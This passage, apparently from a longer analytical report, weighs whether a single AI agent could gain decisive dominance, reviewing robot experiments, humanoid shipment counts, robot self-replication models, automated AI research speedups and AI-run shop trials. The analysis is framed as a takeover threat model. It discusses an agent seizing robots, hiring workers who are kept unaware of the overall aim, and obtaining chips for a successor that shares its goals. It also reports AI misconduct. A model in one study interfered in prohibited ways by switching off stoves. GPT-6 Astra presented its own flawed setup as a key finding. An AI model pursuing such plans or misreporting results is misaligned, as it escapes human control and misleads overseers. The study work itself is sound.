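Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment that August in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Next, they had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light) and write a program to steer the robot. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball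 by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint.

Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The team using Claude came closest. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back. The same team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. The experiment had only two teams, both made up of people who use Claude every day, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the model helped.

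Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch: Phase two* that Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of them. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 needed 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic had made no special effort to make its models better at robotics.

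Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It was about 19 times as fast as Claude's human team at the programming but no better than the novices at this last physical step. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but it couldn't correct the next push when the ball rolled off course, as a person with a controller does. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too, given more time and better supporting software.

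### How a model moves a robot

Reaction time is part of the difficulty. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay balanced, while a language model produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They paused their simulator between commands so the models weren't penalized for slowness. Even then, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, and the best model completed only 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks when it steered a simulated arm directly.

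Engineers therefore usually use a separate, faster model to control movement. A common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for the motors. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* describes a typical setup from 2026, in which a robot arm has one camera on its wrist and another external camera, each sending 15 images a second. The model receives these images and an instruction such as "Rearrange the cups," and outputs seven numbers, six for the positions of the joints and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras send new images, and the model calculates the next seven numbers.

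To train such a model, a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task, and the model is then adjusted until its output at each recorded moment is close to what the person did. In this case, 203 demonstrations covered four tasks, and the basic version of the model earned 64 percent of the available points on those tasks. Developers often start with a model already trained on text and images, so it can recognise an object such as a teapot before it is trained to lift one.

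This method has worked better than some experts expected. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, expecting the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

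He doesn't expect them sooner partly because robots need so much data. A robot that has learned to fold a sock may fail with a different sock, table or lamp, and Holson says that each step towards handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but somebody has to record most robot data in real time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the robotics blog itcanthink, suggests that π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, still ranks near the top because it learned from tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data, which many newer rivals don't have.

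Touch is another limit. Touch sensors are expensive and delicate, and Physical Intelligence's robots do without them. Instead, a camera near the fingers shows how their rubber and the object bend, and the model infers the force from that. This method wouldn't help a robot find keys in a pocket. Better hardware alone doesn't solve the problem either. 1X's home robot NEO has hands that can sense touch, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

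As in large freelance projects, small error rates add up. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes finishes about 37 percent of 100-step jobs. Robots' gears also loosen and their cables fray, so a movement that worked in training may miss by a few millimetres a year later. Unlike testing a program a million times, attempting a physical task that often would damage the hardware and ruin many grippers.

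### Unfamiliar tasks and homes

Robots do much worse outside the conditions they trained in. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve control models for humanoids. The model that handled new tasks best succeeded 80.2 percent of the time on tasks it had trained on and 25.2 percent on new ones.

Performance can also drop when a robot moves to a different home. *HomeLoop* (2026) simulates a robot that works together with a home's connected devices. Google's open-weight model Gemma completed 60.3 percent of tasks in the main house but only 42 percent of the same tasks in ten other homes. A simple scripted program had completed all of these tasks, so they were possible. Gemma also began to interfere in prohibited ways. In seven of the eight homes where the situation arose, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

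The best-known figure of this kind is a failure rate of about 88 percent on household tasks in BEHAVIOR, a benchmark that, as Stanford HAI explains, runs in simulated homes. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* takes the figure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and contrasts it with a success rate of 89.4 percent on a simpler benchmark. The figure is evidence that long household chores are hard for robot software, but it doesn't measure how often robots fail in people's houses.

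Physical tests are rarer because somebody has to own the robot and put everything back after each attempt. itcanthink gives an organiser's account of a contest for home robots in which about 60 teams entered and the organisers briefly tried three of the entries in a real apartment.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), from Positronic Robotics, is one of the more careful physical tests. Four publicly available models controlled the same arm, which had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The supervisor didn't know which model was running and could intervene only by stopping the arm for safety. The two best models averaged about 77 seconds per item, with each permanent failure counted as four minutes. A person steering the same arm by remote control averaged 10.5 seconds, about seven times faster.

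Safety stops ended 4.2 percent of the runs for the two best models and 18.6 percent for the worst. At *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), an event in April, the test's makers said the average time between human assists was about four minutes. At that rate, a robot would need help about 120 times in an eight-hour shift. Private models may do better, and the researchers didn't tune each model for the task. But all four models had trained on 13 hours of demonstrations of this exact task, so they would probably do worse on unfamiliar work.

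General-purpose models add some flexibility, though not yet much. Berman and colleagues used language models to supervise a vision-language-action model in simulation. On familiar tasks, every language model made the results worse, partly by overruling good commands. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never finish alone, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. With a real robot dog, however, no model completed even one lap of an office corridor. In another trial, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

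### Demonstrations with a person at the controls

A person may be remotely controlling the humanoids seen doing housework in videos, so the videos don't necessarily show that the assessment above is out of date. The Russian magazine Computerra reported in October 2026 that NEO, on sale for $20,000, worked under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, who supplied the perception and judgement for its chores.

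Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers that month. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting by itself. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and Token Runner couldn't check the last. A missing label doesn't prove that someone was steering the robot, but a company with an autonomous robot has an obvious reason to mention it.

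Remote-controlled work is still useful evidence about a robot's hardware. If a person can cook a meal through a robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for cooking and only the control is missing. A better control model could then reach every compatible robot as a software update, perhaps overnight. How much an agent would gain from this depends on how many robots are already in use.

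### How many humanoids there are

Factories have used robot arms for decades, but most of them repeat motions that engineers programmed in advance. Humanoid robots attract more attention because they could, in principle, take over jobs designed for people. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 432 percent more than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). China accounted for about 78 percent of them.

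Other counts differ a lot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, as 廖 (2026) reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Some of the gap may be due to whether each count includes wheeled robots.

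*Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports the research firm Counterpoint's breakdown of the 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19 percent guided visitors or served in shops. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or roughly 4,000 robots between them. Some work on production lines for electronics and car parts. An agent that seized all 22,000 would mostly control robots used outside factories and warehouses.

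### Robots that build robots

The number of robots could grow very quickly if robots built more robots. Forethought, a research organisation, developed this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). A country with full employment gains little by doubling its factories, because it has no spare workers to staff them. Once robots can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, factories can produce their own workforce, and growth compounds. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human labor, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. They discuss doubling times as short as a week.

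In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates slower growth without assuming any new technology beyond AI that can do all human cognitive work. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings each one needs. He then calculates how fast all of these industries could expand together if robots did the work and most of the output went into building more capacity. An essential input that grows slowly holds back everything that depends on it. He finds that the industries could double in size roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years once he allows for construction time.

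A simplified version has only one product. If each year every robot adds *a* robots' worth of capacity and a share *w* of the robots wears out, the fleet grows at a rate of *a* − *w* and doubles in 0.69 / (*a* − *w*) years. With *a* at 0.69, the fleet doubles in one year if no robots wear out, and in about 1.9 years if a third wear out each year. Binder's tables already account for replacing worn-out equipment.

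Suppose an agent starts with 25,000 humanoids, close to IDC's half-year count, and that these robots can run every stage of making more robots, which is a very generous assumption. If the number doubles every *d* years, the agent has 25,000 × 2^(*t*/*d*) robots after *t* years. Nine doublings give 12.8 million robots, about the number of people who work in American manufacturing.

| Doubling time | After one week | After three months | After one year | Time to reach 12.8 million |
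|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25,300 | 29,700 | 50,000 | 9 years |
| Three months | 26,400 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 27 months |
| One week | 50,000 | 205 million | More than the available materials allow | 9 weeks |

To reach 12.8 million within a week, the fleet would have to double about every 19 hours, and no factory comes close to that rate. Based on Binder's figures, the agent would have gained about 300 robots by the end of the week.

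IDC's figures imply that humanoid robot production is already doubling about every five months. But people are building these robots with parts, money and workers from the rest of the economy. Robots that had to make their own chips and motors would lose that help. Binder's forecast also depends on it at the start. He expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because investors would fund it heavily and construction workers would build the factories. Even so, he thinks total output would take several years to double for the first time.

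Some jobs may resist automation. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed a human, output could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This argument is weaker when the remaining task takes years to learn, as a former truck driver would find with repairing the machines that print advanced chips. Binder's larger assumption is that AI can do all human cognitive work, and he says current systems aren't close to that.

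If Binder is right about the growth rate, a lead of a few years could still be enormous. A country that started two years before its rivals would have four times their output, and he notes that it could turn this into weapons. A country with a fifth of the world's industry would match the rest of the world combined in two years if its output doubled every year while everyone else's stayed flat. That could become a decisive strategic advantage, but the country would have started with mines, power stations and an army. Rivals would also have two years to copy it or try to stop it.

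### Human workers in place of robots

An agent could skip most of this growth by directing people, who already outnumber humanoid robots by more than a hundred thousand to one. People have dexterous hands and a good sense of touch, and they can usually handle unfamiliar objects. Directing human labor is the first phase in Davidson and MacAskill's account, and Binder expects factories to employ more people while robots are still scarce.

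The agent would first need money. At $30 an hour, the wage Binder uses, 10,000 full-time workers would cost about $600 million a year before materials and buildings. The agent would also need cameras or sensors to check the work, and instructions that people could follow. Project Fetch suggests that AI can provide useful instructions, since novices with Claude learned to program a robot in a day. But the biology trial with beginners suggests that advice doesn't replace hands-on experience. Experienced technicians are scarcer than beginners and more likely to recognise what they are making.

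An agent that directs people doesn't make them much faster, either. A well-run building site wastes less time, but concrete still needs time to set and workers still need to sleep.

Workers can also quit or call the police, which robots under the agent's control can't. The agent might hide its purpose by giving each supplier only a small part of the job. The Manhattan Project suggests that this can work on a large scale. It employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and most didn't know what they were making. But the project had the American government's money, land and secrecy laws. An agent would have to persuade a government or a very large company to provide the same, or already control one.

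## AI research: whether automation gives one system a decisive lead

A defender of the dominance scenario can accept the obstacles agents face in biology and robotics and still expect one system to win, because an agent would need to master only AI research at first. A system that can't fold a sock or tell which of the proteins it designs will work could then build a better system that can. AI research also avoids many of the delays of physical work.

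"Self-improvement" here usually means building a successor. An agent can improve its own tools and notes, but a large gain in ability normally requires a new model, which a company trains on many thousands of chips. An agent pursuing its own project would need access to those chips and would have to make sure that the new model pursued the same project.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

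Good described the feedback in general terms in 1965. For today's AI companies, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
2. Better AI therefore arrives sooner than it would have done.
3. The better AI does more of the research, and does it faster, so the next improvement arrives sooner still.
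4. The feedback continues until one system is far more capable than any person.
5. That system quickly learns whatever it still lacks, including biology and robotics.
6. Rivals that started later are now too far behind to resist it.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI that speeds up AI research would keep accelerating its own progress. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one tends to take more work. Suppose that the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes 12 months, and that doubling the ability doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel out and ability doubles once a year. If each needs three times as much, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down despite the feedback.

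But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as much research, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the tenth takes less than one. An endless series of doublings would fit into 48 months. No real system could double forever, but the example shows how an explosion could look ordinary for years and then finish quickly.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR study, notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months. That would be fast enough to cause enormous trouble, though slower than the few days in the scenario.

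### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

The argument's starting point, that AI does much of the research, is already partly true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that the company's staff give to agents. It estimates that in October agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

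Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

An agent that succeeds on 46 percent of tasks saves less than 46 percent of a researcher's time, because the researcher has to check every result. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result and redoes every failure from scratch. At March's success rate, the task takes an average of 159 minutes of the researcher's time. At October's 46 percent it takes 117 minutes, making the researcher about 1.5 times as fast. At 79 percent it takes 58 minutes, making the researcher about three times as fast. The real speedups are probably larger, since a failed attempt often contains something useful and a researcher can run several agents at once.

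OpenAI's researchers run a lot of AI agents. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI put the October figure at $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but its researchers wouldn't use this much AI if they found it useless.

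People still chose the goals. Agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with unclear outcomes, so the success rates are somewhat uncertain.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

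### Where agents still fail as researchers

Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that the best models are still unreliable at noticing when a result is wrong, which is part of what an intern must learn to become a researcher. Models also struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong reported that no model met the standard for employees in the November round, where Fable 5.2 met an average of 82 percent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so that index misses something that matters in real work.

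In the October round, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human reviewer caught the mistake. In a fully automated self-improvement project, the next agent might have designed its experiments around the false result.

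The test is limited as evidence about AI companies because Epoch AI studies AI but does not train leading models, and its tasks include graphic design. Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which AI companies have a lot of. Two Claude models also performed at a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job soon takes up most of the time. Computer engineers use a formula for this called Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is the factor by which it does so, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

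1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

For example, if AI speeds up the tasks that take 80 percent of a research project's time by a factor of 100, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it goes about 4.8 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 5.

| Share of the work sped up | Gain at 10 times the speed | Gain at 100 times the speed | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
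| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

To fit a year of research into a week, a company would have to work 52 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make this possible only if it did more than 98 percent of the work. The other 2 percent includes meetings, approvals, and the weeks a training run takes on the chips.

Defenders of the argument reply that *p* is not fixed, because agents keep taking over new kinds of work, as the rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months suggests. Epoch AI has dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right on the first try and staff now partly automate the job. The table shows that the last few percentage points matter most. At 100 times the speed, raising *p* from 80 to 95 percent more than triples the gain.

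The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, so it can understate the gain when cheap labor makes a different method worthwhile. For example, instead of having an expert spend a week choosing the best of 20 ideas, a company could have agents test all 20.

The reply is right about the direction but barely addresses the last 2 percent. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. This could happen, but it assumes that judging which results to trust will be about as easy to automate as coding has been.

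### How much faster Anthropic is going

Better evidence on the total gain comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 with access to internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

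The public evidence for this is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

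METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best. Measurement is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

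Still, Anthropic had a reason to play down the number, and its own estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

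The size of the doubling surprised some people who study this closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But at twice the old pace, a year of progress takes six months, and it took an entire company's staff, chips and many agents to produce that gain. The speedup is evidence that the feedback has started, but much weaker evidence that a single agent could run it alone.

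### Whether computing power for experiments holds research back

The main dispute is now about whether the supply of chips would limit automated AI research. Researchers have to test new ideas for training models, and each test needs chips. If a thousand agents each have an idea to test, but the company has only enough chips to run fifty tests at a time, most of the ideas will have to wait.

Cotra tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for overall progress to have doubled. Her argument uses "effective compute", a measure that combines the gains from larger training runs and better methods. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines the effective compute gained between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power, using the methods of its time, to match the newer one.

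Better software is only one of the two sources of this growth, so it has to speed up by more than the total. If half of past progress came from software, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If two thirds did, 2.5 times would be enough. This matches the range that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers reasonable. She assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labor, and a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labor. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, her final estimate is very roughly ten times as much labor. Anthropic employees, asked informally, estimated their own speedup at about twelve times.

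Cotra finds this alarming, and it is, since a tenfold gain in labor would have been hard to believe two years ago. She argues that the gain could compound as models improve, and that simply extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. But on the same assumptions, if half of past progress came from methods, fitting a year's progress into a week would require methods to improve about 100 times as fast. That would take more than 10,000 times as much labor with the same chips for experiments. Formulas this simple are unreliable so far from the data they describe, but the size of the estimate suggests that labor alone won't get research to that speed.

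Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's 80 percent figure overstates AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli points to the compute used for experiments. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas, and those chips contributed to the acceleration too. He uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling both labor and compute doubles progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by only 46 percent, so more than half of the increase depends on the extra compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent once he accounts for the added chips.

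AI could fairly be credited with the whole gain, because the company added the chips to make use of faster researchers. The difference between faster research and more chips still matters for the dominance scenario, because an agent can't obtain a new data centre just by thinking faster. It would have to buy, rent or steal the computing power, and other companies are already competing for it.

Recent events at OpenAI suggest that chips are scarce even now. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. One would expect this if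 researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. The restriction is also an example of people slowing the work down. OpenAI had already paused this kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

A shortage of chips may not stop the feedback, for two reasons. Better methods let the same chips do more, so progress in research partly relieves the shortage. Agents may also learn to choose better experiments, or to run smaller ones first, although methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, the part that would be most useful for settling the question.

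### How far ahead the leader is

Even an intelligence explosion would not make one system dominant if several companies went through it at about the same time. The leading companies are currently close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index, two more than Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. So no model led in everything, even among tasks that computers can mark.

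Open-weight models are also close behind the leading models. The AI Security Institute estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to six months. With a gap this size, anyone with enough hardware, including people defending themselves against the leader, can run a model close to this summer's best by winter.

But published models may understate the lead. Companies use stronger models internally before they release them, and Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include these models. A company could keep its best system for its own research, much as Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool kept its tools to itself. If its rivals did the same, outsiders would know very little about who was ahead.

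How much a lead matters also depends on how fast everyone is moving. In the earlier example, doublings come closer and closer together over 48 months. If a rival follows the same path six months later, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as the rival after 21 months and about 14 times as capable after 45 months, though the rival is still only six months behind. This is the best argument for expecting a small lead to become decisive, and today's narrow gaps do not refute it.

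The argument depends on the leader keeping its methods secret when they are most valuable. But researchers change jobs, and rivals can learn a lot from a released product or steal a model's parameters. If a rival copied each improvement after one month instead of six, the leader would be only about twice as capable as the rival at month 45, instead of 14 times. The argument also depends on the doublings continuing into the final months, when demand for chips would be greatest.

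### Whether a lead becomes dominance

Being 14 times as capable would not necessarily give one system what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A weaker side can often prevent that without matching the stronger one. For instance, a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can deter an attack without having the best AI.

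Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe what a large lead might give the United States, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very effective influence campaigns. They also accept that a small lead could compound. But they think it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Rivals might also catch up later or gain an advantage outside AI.

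*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Supporters of racing reason that AI able to do most work would bring economic and technological superiority, which would lead to military superiority. But each step takes time and physical production, so rivals can respond along the way.

Both papers warn that a country which expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. The possibility of resistance makes dominance by one system less likely, but the resistance itself might be very dangerous.

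These arguments may not hold for a system far beyond human ability, which might find a way to disable an opponent's weapons that nobody has thought of. But there is no evidence yet of such an ability, and the system would have to predict reliably that its method would work the first time, against equipment it could not test in advance.

### RAND's model of a lead that compounds

A lead could also become permanent through economic growth, without a surprise weapon. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two economies, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do all human work. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. These effects widen the gaps, while imitation and slow investment limit them.

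A simplified version with two gaps shows when the lead grows. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in quality and *z* its advantage in use, both measured in logarithms. Imitation shrinks them at rates *a* and *b*, while use improves quality at rate *β* and quality encourages use at rate *ρ*:

change in *x* = *βz* − *ax*

change in *z* = *ρx* − *bz*

The gaps grow if *βρ* is greater than *ab*, and otherwise they shrink or level off. Suppose imitation removes 20 percent of the quality gap and 10 percent of the use gap each year, so that *ab* is 0.02. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.2, *βρ* is 0.04 and the leader pulls away, but the gaps grow by only about 5.6 percent a year, so a twofold lead takes roughly 12 years to become fourfold. A self-reinforcing lead can therefore still leave rivals many years to respond.

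Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, because nobody knows the real rates. In some the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but experience and reinvestment could also produce it. The follower had a much better chance if it acted while the gap was small. Acting late could still delay or prevent dominance that came from experience and reinvestment, but it generally did little against an established intelligence explosion.

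These results support part of the scenario, because they show that an early lead need not fade. They are less informative about an agent acting alone, because Sytsma models the leader as a whole economy with its own hardware and capital, and assumes that its AI works reliably and stays under human control. An agent would have to take such a lead from the people who owned it before using it for itself.

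## Management: agents that run shops and take over office decisions

In the gradual forecast, companies give agents the authority to order stock, set prices, and hire and dismiss people, so the agents don't have to take it. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI behaves when it has real responsibilities, have given agents this authority over small businesses. Their experiments are good evidence of how well agents manage a business, but weak evidence of what ordinary companies will do.

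### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, which lasted about a month in 2025. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small fridge and some baskets of goods in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic told it to make a profit. It could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, talk to customers and change prices without asking anyone. Andon Labs' staff did the restocking and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

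The shop lost money. Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, but it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Tungsten cubes became a fad among the staff, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

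Anthropic's follow-up in December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gave the agent an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It isn't clear how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, and customers had also begun to tire of haggling.

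Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management.

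Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. This is discouraging for companies that want to replace human reviewers with a second agent, although an agent running on a different model might catch more. Another added agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

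People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and they approved every purchase because Claudius had no way to pay. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee misled Claudius about how colleagues had voted. Claudius then seemed to confuse the name with the job and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic had to step in and give the post to Cash as planned. When the Wall Street Journal got its own machine, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

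Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. By June 2026, one of its founders was telling Fortune (2026) that people couldn't do much better at running the office vending machine. That may be right, but the job is so small that even an excellent manager would have little room to outperform an average one.

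### A shop and a café with human staff

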